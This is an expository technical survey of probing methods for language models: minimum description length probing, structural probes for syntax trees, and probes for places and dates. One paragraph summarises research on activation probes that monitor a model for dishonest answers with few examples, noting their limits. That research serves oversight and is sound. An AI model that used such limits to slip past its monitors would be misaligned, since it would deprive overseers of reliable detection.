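An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained network. A more constrained version, similar to probes in earlier studies of syntax, extracted only 23 bits from the best English model. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a deep network, so if that network missed some of the information, BERT's true share is lower than 90%.

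Even a probe with the right architecture shows only what a component could extract with suitable weights. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights that BERT's attention heads had learned, no head produced patterns that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads may use the syntactic information collectively, with each using part of it, or they may not use most of it.

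## Minimum description length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that, unlike usable information, accounts for how hard it is to find a good probe. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs, called the codelength, is calculated without actually sending anything.

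If Alice and Bob already share a trained probe p, Alice can send n labels in −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ) bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. A label takes 1 bit if the probe assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if the probability is 0.9. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits when there are K equally likely classes. The mutual information between the representations and the labels limits how much any probe can compress the labels on average.

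But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so she also has to send it, directly or indirectly. If the bits for the probe weren't counted, a huge probe that had memorized every label would bring the codelength close to zero.

### Two ways of paying for the probe

The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. Before looking at the labels, Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights θ. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need a precise value and wide for the others. The codelength is

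L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|hᵢ)], with θ drawn from β

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels given the probe. If the prior spreads a weight evenly over an interval and β narrows it to one eighth of that interval, describing the weight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A weight that stays as uncertain as under the prior takes no bits. Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the probe.

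The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the kind of probe, the training algorithm and the random seed, and then divide the labels into blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n:

1. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label.
2. Both of them train a probe on the labels sent so far. They get identical probes because they use the same data, algorithm and seed.
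3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

The codelength is therefore

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first i blocks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends this code for neural networks because their number of weights is a poor guide to their effective complexity.

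Suppose that Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000, once with activations from network A and once with activations from network B:

| Labels | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–400 | 401–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, bits per label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | |
| Network A, bits | 100 | 50 | 70 | 180 | 400 |
| Network B, bits per label | 1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
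| Network B, bits | 100 | 95 | 140 | 180 | 515 |

The last probe is equally good for both networks, so an ordinary comparison of final scores would show no difference. Network B's code is 115 bits longer because its probes needed more labels to become good. If a probe trained on all 1,000 labels also has a loss of 0.3 bits per label, the labels themselves account for 300 bits of each code. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder, 100 bits for A and 215 for B, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe.

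The codelength depends on how the data is divided into blocks. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) notes that with only two blocks, the training data and the held-out data, the codelength of the second block is the ordinary held-out loss. With smaller blocks, the codelength also depends on how quickly the probe learns.

### Real and random labels on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word type a random part-of-speech tag. They used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a kind that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Each cell shows the result for the real tags, then the result for the random tags. Codelengths are in kilobits. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free embedding.

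| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Sending these tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags cost more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet they still cost 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. (The paper's text says "at least twice", which its own figures support only for layers 1 and 2.)

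Accuracy at layer 0 correctly measures how well the tags can be predicted from the embedding, although Voita and Titov describe it as wrong. Random tags depend only on the word, which the embedding identifies, while real tags also depend on context that the embedding lacks. Codelength also reflects the larger probe, or the additional labels, needed to learn the random tags. The variational method removes unneeded units from the probe during training. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

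Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed also changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy. Layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one seed, but they scored 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength with all five seeds.

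This doesn't settle whether layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2, a question on which accuracy and selectivity gave conflicting results. Layer 1 has the shorter code for the random tags too, so words are again easier to recognize there. The difference in code length between the two tasks, which amounts to selectivity measured in bits, is larger at layer 2 (509 kilobits) than at layer 1 (385 kilobits).

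Codelength also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones more sharply than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding with random ones and ran seven edge-probing tasks. For parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For phrase types, the code grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits, close to the 1,149 kilobits for the embedding alone.

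Small differences in codelength warrant more caution. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network than for the trained one, at 54.3 kilobits compared with 56.8. For named entities, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2, but the online code was one kilobit shorter for layer 2.

The number of bits needed to describe the probe can also be misleading on its own. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) compared versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text, and generally found that probes on the untrained version needed the fewest bits. Those probes had barely learned the task, so they were short to describe.

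### Codelength and what a model learns to use

A fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained network trained further for a specific task, may not use information that a probe can read. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The model predicted that "the judge followed the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. In the training data, the answer was "yes" for 90% of the sentence pairs with shared words, but the other 10% were evidence against this shortcut.

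Lovering and colleagues distinguished a target feature t, which always determines the label, from a spurious feature s, which usually occurs with t. They hypothesized that which feature a model uses depends on how easily each can be extracted and how much evidence the training data contain against relying on s. They measured relative extractability as the ratio of online codelengths, MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is high when t is easier to extract. They varied the evidence against s by changing the share of training examples that had s without t.

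In a first test, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, the two features had similar codelengths, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, in which the 2 did not predict the label. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its codelength was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept relying on the 2 even with many counterexamples. The target's codelength, 398 kilobits, was about twice the length needed to send the 200,000 labels without a probe. An online code can be this long because probes trained on the first few blocks overfit and assign high probability to wrong labels.

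Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. They recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model reached an F-score above 0.99. This share tended to be smaller when the target feature's relative extractability was higher, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested the same idea on models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and found the same kind of bias.

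These results connect codelength to behavior less directly than they appear to. Lovering and colleagues computed the codelengths without freezing any weights, so they measured how quickly the whole network learns a feature, not how quickly a probe can read it from fixed activations. That makes it less surprising that the codelengths predict what the same network learns during fine-tuning. They also say they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. Finally, the experiments concern which features a network will use after more training, while most probing studies examine which ones it already uses.

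### Dependence on the size of the dataset

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that codelength depends on n, the number of labels the researcher has. The online codelength is roughly the area from 0 to n under the curve L(i), the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on i examples. If the labels can't be predicted perfectly, this area grows without limit as n grows, and which of two representations has the shorter codelength can change.

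In one example, the label is the parity (odd or even) of the sum of certain bits in a string of d bits. One representation is the label itself, flipped at random with some probability. The other is the raw string. With far fewer than d examples, the noisy label has the shorter code because a probe can use it immediately. With far more than d examples, a suitable learner can work out which bits matter and predict the label perfectly from the raw string, which then has the shorter code.

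The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the number of examples. With 461 part-of-speech examples, the codelengths for layers 0, 1 and 2 were 885, 1,009 and 1,018 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so layer 0, the context-free embedding, looked best. With 474,838 examples, the codelengths were about 92,400, 52,600 and 65,500 nats, and layer 0 looked worst.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε instead of the number of examples. They define two measures:

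- Surplus description length is Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i from 1 upward. It counts only the loss above the target.
- ε sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. It is the number of labels a probe needs to reach the target.

In the worked example, let ε be 0.35 bits. Network A reaches it with 200 labels and network B with 400. The surplus is 65 + 15 = 80 bits for A and 65 + 60 + 70 = 195 bits for B. If Alice sends another 10,000 labels at 0.3 bits each, the codelengths become nearly equal, at 3,400 and 3,515 bits, but the surpluses don't change.

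On ELMo, with ε = 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples to reach the target and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 didn't reach it even with all the data. With only 461 examples, no layer reached the target, so the method gave only lower bounds and couldn't identify the best layer. Someone has to choose ε, and the choice can determine the result. In the parity example, the noisy label comes out ahead if the target is lenient but is ruled out if it is strict. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target. Their measures still depend on the kind of probe and how it is trained.

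Researchers mostly use codelength to compare representations on the same examples, where the objection matters less. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh et al., 2021) took a longer code for gender or race as a sign that this information had been removed. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova et al., 2026) applied codelength to explanation scores instead of activations. It tested methods that score how much each word of a supplied text contributed to a model's answer. A probe used the five highest scores to predict whether the model had answered from the text or from memory, and the average online codelength per label measured how informative the scores were. The study also used mutual information, but added codelength because mutual information doesn't penalize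 complexity and is prone to overfitting. The two measures gave similar results, and by both, the scores from two widely used methods, one based on gradients and one on attention, were not very informative.

### How many labels a probe needs

Common probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how many a researcher needs to establish that one probe or representation does better than another. They start from a pilot study in which the two accuracies differ by Δ. A theorem from learning theory then limits how far a trained probe's accuracy can fall short of the best possible one. Requiring that this gap be at most Δ/2 gives

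n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / Δ²

where |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ = 10⁻⁸ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the difference quadruples the number of training examples.

They checked the recommendations with a power analysis, which estimates how often a significance test would detect the difference. The usual standard is a power of 0.8.

| Comparison | Difference in pilot studies | Recommended training examples | Training examples at which power sufficed |
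|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged BERT, swapped words | 0.09–0.15 | 17,000–50,000 | 1,024 |
| BERT and averaged word vectors, tense | 0.01–0.05 | 158,000–4.6 million | 16,384 |
| Linear and nonlinear probe, swapped words | 0.01–0.02 | 0.8–7.8 million | not reached at 65,600 |

Where there was a difference to detect, the recommended dataset sizes were always large enough, but they were far larger than necessary and varied up to 29-fold with the size of the pilot study. They also rest on a miscount of the number of possible probes, |F|. Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × (D + 1) for a probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, but the correct number is (2³²)^(D+1). For activations with 768 entries, the correct count would make the recommendations more than 350 times larger. The power analysis doesn't depend on this theorem and is the more useful guide. In the last comparison, Zhu and colleagues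 conclude that there may be no real difference to find, in which case collecting more data wouldn't help.

Sometimes a researcher can't collect more examples of one class. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider monitoring a language model for rare misbehavior, with plenty of normal examples and one to ten bad ones. They trained probes to detect spam from Gemma-2-9b's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. One set of probes received equal numbers of negative and positive examples, and the other received 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty.

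With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had another language model write more spam. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse, probably because they overfitted the style of the generated text. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not consistently.

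These results don't fully support the word "reliable" in the title. Tyagi and Heimersheim chose the five best kinds of probe using the same scores they report, and they tested the spam probes only on emails that the model could classify correctly. When they moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 points. They also caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so success with spam doesn't guarantee that a few examples will be enough for complex misbehavior.

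## Structural probes for syntax trees

The probes described so far predict a label for a word, phrase or sentence. A syntax tree links all the words of a sentence, so *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that predicts the distances between words in the tree. It tests whether a matrix can transform the activations so that words close together in the tree also have activations that are close together.

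### From trees to distances and back

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog", and "dog" attaches to "barked", the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, so "the" is at distance 1 from "dog" and 2 from "barked". These distances determine the tree, because two words share an edge exactly when they are at distance 1.

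Tree distance can differ greatly from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's informal account of the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the text, but their tree distance is 4 because the path between them runs through "to", "went" and "chef". "Chef" is at distance 1 from "was", which fits the meaning, since the chef is the one without food.

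The probe consists of a matrix B with k rows and one column for each entry of the activation. Its predicted distance between words i and j is

D(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where ‖v‖² is the squared length of a vector v, the sum of its squared entries. If T(i, j) is the true tree distance and |s| is the number of words in sentence s, training minimizes

L = Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} |T(i, j) − D(i, j)|

The division by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from dominating the loss.

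To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to link the two closest words and then keep adding the shortest remaining link that doesn't close a loop. These links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. This probe has its own matrix B, trained so that ‖Bh_i‖² approximates the depth of word i. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent and the other is its head.

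### Why the distance is squared

Suppose B places "the" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 0) and "barked" at (0, 1). The squared distances are 1 from "the" to "dog", 1 from "dog" to "barked" and 2 from "the" to "barked", as in the tree. The ordinary distance from "the" to "barked" would be √2, or about 1.41.

Ordinary distances would work for this sentence if the three points lay on a line, but they fail when a word has three neighbors in the tree. Each pair of neighbors would have to be 2 apart with the shared word halfway between them, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. With squared distances, each neighbor can lie one unit from the word along its own perpendicular axis. This works for any tree, because if every edge has its own perpendicular direction, a path of m edges has a squared length of m by Pythagoras's theorem. An exact copy of a tree with n words takes n − 1 dimensions.

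Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because doing so worked better in practice, but they did not explain why. Coenen and colleagues later gave a geometric explanation.

### Scores on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their main measure was the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true edges that appear in the predicted tree, ignoring punctuation. They also computed the rank correlation between true and predicted distances and the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

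| Representation | UUAS | Rank correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of embeddings, weighted toward nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on the embeddings | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
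| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half of the edges right, so a UUAS of 50 requires no knowledge of syntax. The untrained layer scores 11 points higher than this baseline, mostly through simple departures from the chain. BERT-large scores another 23 points higher. The probe scores poorly on context-free embeddings, so it can't have learned to produce this gain from the words alone.

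The paper concludes that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the geometry of these networks. That claim is too strong, because a UUAS of 82.5 means that the probe gets about three edges wrong in an average 20-word sentence. The information it finds fits in a small part of the activation space. Scores stopped rising once B had 64 to 128 rows, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 entries. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) calls this part of the space the syntactic subspace and compares it across languages.

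### The same matrix trained as a parser

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked why a probe for syntax needs a new training method when parsers, programs that compute syntax trees, already have one. They kept the matrix B and replaced the loss with that of an older parser:

loss = (total D over the true edges) − (total D over the edges of the minimum spanning tree)

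This loss is zero when the two trees match. Suppose the predicted distances in "the dog barked" are 1, 1 and 1.2. The parser's loss is zero because these distances separate near words from far ones well enough to produce the correct spanning tree. The structural probe still has an error of 0.8 because the third distance, between "the" and "barked", should be 2.

On multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where the gap was 11.1 points. The probe had a higher rank correlation in all nine. But when Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favor. They tentatively recommend UUAS because researchers understand it better.

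The better score depends on the claim being tested. The parser shows that a linear transformation can recover more edges than the structural probe does, so the probe's UUAS underestimates how much syntax is linearly decodable. However, Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is about the distances between all pairs of words, which a correct spanning tree doesn't establish.

### Nonsense words in real sentences

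Words that are linked in a syntax tree are often related in meaning, as "dog" and "barked" are, so a probe might link words because of what they mean. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They made these by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English test sentences with invented words that had matching endings. For example, "the dog barked" might become "the blick gorped", which has the same tree.

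For the parser-style probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of context-free word vectors with position information. The structural probe did worse, and BERT's lead in rank correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037 over a baseline that predicted the most common tree for each sentence length, regardless of the words. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a baseline that linked each word to the next.

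Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they draw no conclusion about what BERT encodes. Even the first conclusion needs some caution, because invented words are new to the network as well as to the probe. The activations are therefore out-of-distribution, and a probe that relied only on syntax might also lose accuracy on them. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would help separate these explanations, but there weren't enough invented words to do so.

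### The choice of grammar

The correct tree also depends on the linguistic theory behind the annotations. For "slept in the garden", Universal Dependencies, a scheme used for many languages, attaches "garden" to "slept" and "in" to "garden". Schemes closer to the surface order attach "in" to "slept" and "garden" to "in". The distance between "slept" and "garden" is 1 under Universal Dependencies and 2 under the alternative, so the same activations can get different scores. A baseline that links each word to the next also scores differently, with one of the three edges right under Universal Dependencies and two under the alternative.

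*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) used structural probes to test whether networks fit some annotation schemes better than others. Hewitt and Manning had hoped that predicting distances would make the choice of scheme matter less, since the overall shape of the tree stays roughly the same. This reasoning supports the rank correlation better than it supports UUAS, which counts a reattached word as an error. Scores from treebanks that use different schemes therefore aren't comparable.

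### Orthogonal, nonlinear and polar versions

Any matrix B rotates the activation space and then stretches or shrinks it along the new axes, apart from a final rotation that leaves distances unchanged. The orthogonal variant by Limisiewicz and Mareček learns the rotation and the stretching factors separately, which makes it easier to see which axes encode syntax. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) instead allows a nonlinear transformation before distances are measured. This probe can find trees that no B can, but its success is weaker evidence about the geometry of the original space.

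Neither version predicts the type of a relation, such as subject or object. The polar probe, which Diego-Simón, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, uses the length of B(h_i − h_j) for distance and its direction for the type of relation. Its additional loss is the average, over pairs of edges e and e′, of

(cos(p_e, p_e′) − same(e, e′))²

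Here p_e is the transformed difference vector for edge e, and swapping the head and dependent reverses its direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and same(e, e′) is 1 if the two edges have the same label and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes all subject edges toward one direction and all object edges toward another.

The two losses can conflict. In "big old dogs", both adjectives attach to "dogs" by the same relation. If both edges had length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "old" would land on the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2, and the spanning tree would wrongly link them. The polar probe therefore can't fully minimize both losses in such sentences.

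### Word order in larger language models

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences, which let them vary one factor at a time.

The probes did much better than baselines based on word order or untransformed activations, but their accuracy fell as the distance between linked words grew. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding a competing noun, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for words deeper in the tree, and at depth 10 the probe was no better than the untransformed activations. But distance mattered more than depth. In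 "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost pair, "fox protects", is the deepest but also the closest together, and the probes found such pairs most easily.

The polar probe misparsed most sentences in which a single phrase separated the subject from the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tended to link the verb to both nouns. It made more errors when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make similar agreement errors, but they seldom misread a sentence this simple.

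The words' predictability to the language model hardly affected the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes should generalize better to nonsensical sentences than to long-range links. The Jabberwocky results don't directly contradict this, since an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech. The errors over long distances could come from the language models or from the probes, whose training data consist largely of links between adjacent words.

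An average score over all edges hides large differences between grammatical relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored each of 42 relations separately in BERT-base and four other models. Probes did best on relations with fixed wording, such as multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries ("was eaten"), and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency doesn't explain this difference, because adverbial clauses are about as common in the training data as passive auxiliaries.

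Besides distance, the variety of a relation's heads made a difference. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with an entropy that discounts similar words:

−Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

where p(x) is how often x is the head and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads give 1 bit if their vectors are unrelated and 0 bits if they are identical. In BERT-base, this entropy and the average and spread of the logarithm of distance together accounted for 74% of the variance in scores between relations. Each additional bit of head variety went with a score about 8 points lower. They interpret this as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract subject relation would look the same whichever verb was involved. It is a correlation across 42 relations, though it also held in the other models.

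### Which parts of the tree appear first

*Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to find where each part of the tree becomes recoverable. The expected layer is the measure behind the claim that BERT works like a pipeline. In BERT, the edges inside subject and object phrases became recoverable in earlier layers than the edges between the main verb and its direct dependents. In GPT-2, both became recoverable at about the same depth.

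The bottom-up order in BERT may partly reflect the distance between words. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main verb's edges span one and three words, while those inside the phrases span one or two. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at recovering long edges in general. They count this as support for a bottom-up order, but the same pattern would appear if deeper layers were only better at handling longer distances.

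Someya and colleagues also related this timing to errors in subject-verb agreement. BERT-base tended to fail when the main verb's edges appeared early, and BERT-large when they appeared late, so they infer that the optimal time is in between. The evidence is thin because the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentence pairs, and the effects point in opposite directions.

### Syntax or its correlates

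Word order and word meaning inflate the scores but don't fully explain them. With the parser-style probe, BERT still beat the baseline by 20 points on nonsense words, even though the baseline had access to word positions. Distance also affects some relations less than others. Links to clauses that serve as the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", cover the widest range of distances. Vigneaux and colleagues found that accuracy on these links hardly declined with distance, which a probe that only linked neighboring words couldn't achieve.

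The activations most plausibly encode real syntactic relations, which the probe recovers together with a strong preference for nearby words. If so, a high UUAS is good evidence about short, common relations but poor evidence about long or deeply nested ones, where syntax and word order differ most. Vigneaux and colleagues also leave open the separate question of whether the networks use these distances to produce their outputs.

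## Probing for places, dates and numbers

Linear probes can also predict quantities well from a language model's activations, including a city's latitude and a person's year of death. Some researchers have inferred that the model contains a map or a timeline of the world, but someone who knew only each place's country could score even higher than the probes, and there is little evidence that models use such a map. Evidence of use is better for numbers in arithmetic, where researchers have replaced the activations with values from a simple formula and the model still found the answer.

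### Scoring a regression probe

In a probe for location, the activations of n place names, usually at each name's last token, form a matrix A with n rows, and the true latitudes and longitudes form a matrix Y with n rows and two columns. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a weight penalty, finds the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The exact solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. When the probe predicts years, Y has a single column.

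Squared error treats longitudes of 179° east and 179° west as 358 degrees apart, although they are two degrees apart on the globe. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues therefore also trained probes to minimize the distance along the Earth's surface between the predicted and true locations.

Most studies report R². Another score, error reduction, compares the probe with one trained on shuffled labels:

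error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

If a probe misses cities by 3,000 km on average and the control probe misses them by 6,000 km, the error reduction is 1 − 3,000/6,000 = 0.5. With squared errors, error reduction equals R² if the control probe always predicts the average. But, as with selectivity, a control probe that does worse than predicting the average makes the real probe look better. This happened when *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) used probes to predict the populations of countries. With a linear probe, GPT-2 had the best error reduction of six models, 0.37, but also the largest error.

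### City locations in early language models

Liétard and colleagues probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the last four layers. The linear probe's error reduction was 0.56 for the larger BERT, 0.45 for the smaller one and 0.36 for GPT-2. Word2Vec embeddings reached 0.50, and with a small nonlinear probe they beat every other model. Average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, often small enough to identify the continent but not the country.

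Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, though larger models encode more. Their comparison of BERT with Word2Vec is not quite equal, because Word2Vec was trained on at least 100 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Probes could still predict with over 80% accuracy whether two countries share a border, so success on such local relations doesn't imply that a model's activations contain an accurate map.

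### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) repeated the test with much larger models and six datasets of 20,000 to 40,000 entries each. Three datasets contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. Of the other three, one lists historical figures with their years of death, one lists songs, films and books with their release dates, and one lists *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates.

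The table shows R² on held-out names for Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, at 60% of the network's depth. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Dataset | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
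| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe performed barely better than the linear one, so the information the probes find is linearly decodable. R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. It was much lower for the Pythia models than for Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to Pythia's smaller training set, which had 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

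Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the place's name made little difference to the probe's R². Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat. For headlines, the probe did better on a period added at the end than on the last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at the period.

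### From a decodable map to a world model

Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and say that a full one would also have to capture causes and changes. Even the modest claim that a model contains a map takes several steps:

1. A linear probe predicts the coordinates of places outside its training data.
2. It can do this because the activations arrange places by position, not because the probe assigns coordinates to features such as "is in Japan".
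3. The arrangement goes beyond associations between words.
4. The network uses the arrangement to produce its outputs.
5. The network therefore has an internal map.

The high R² establishes only the first of these.

### Coordinates or countries

Suppose a model has one direction u_c for each country c and no information about position within countries. If these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a probe with the weights

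w = Σ latitude(c) · u_c

places every city at its country's average latitude. The probe would draw a decent world map, but the geography would come entirely from its training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the training data. They measured a city's error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the city's true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out the city's country. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the center of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned layout, since features for larger regions could produce the same result. For dates, leaving out a whole century raised the error only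 from 0.115 to 0.119, but for most centuries the probe could still learn from the centuries before and after.

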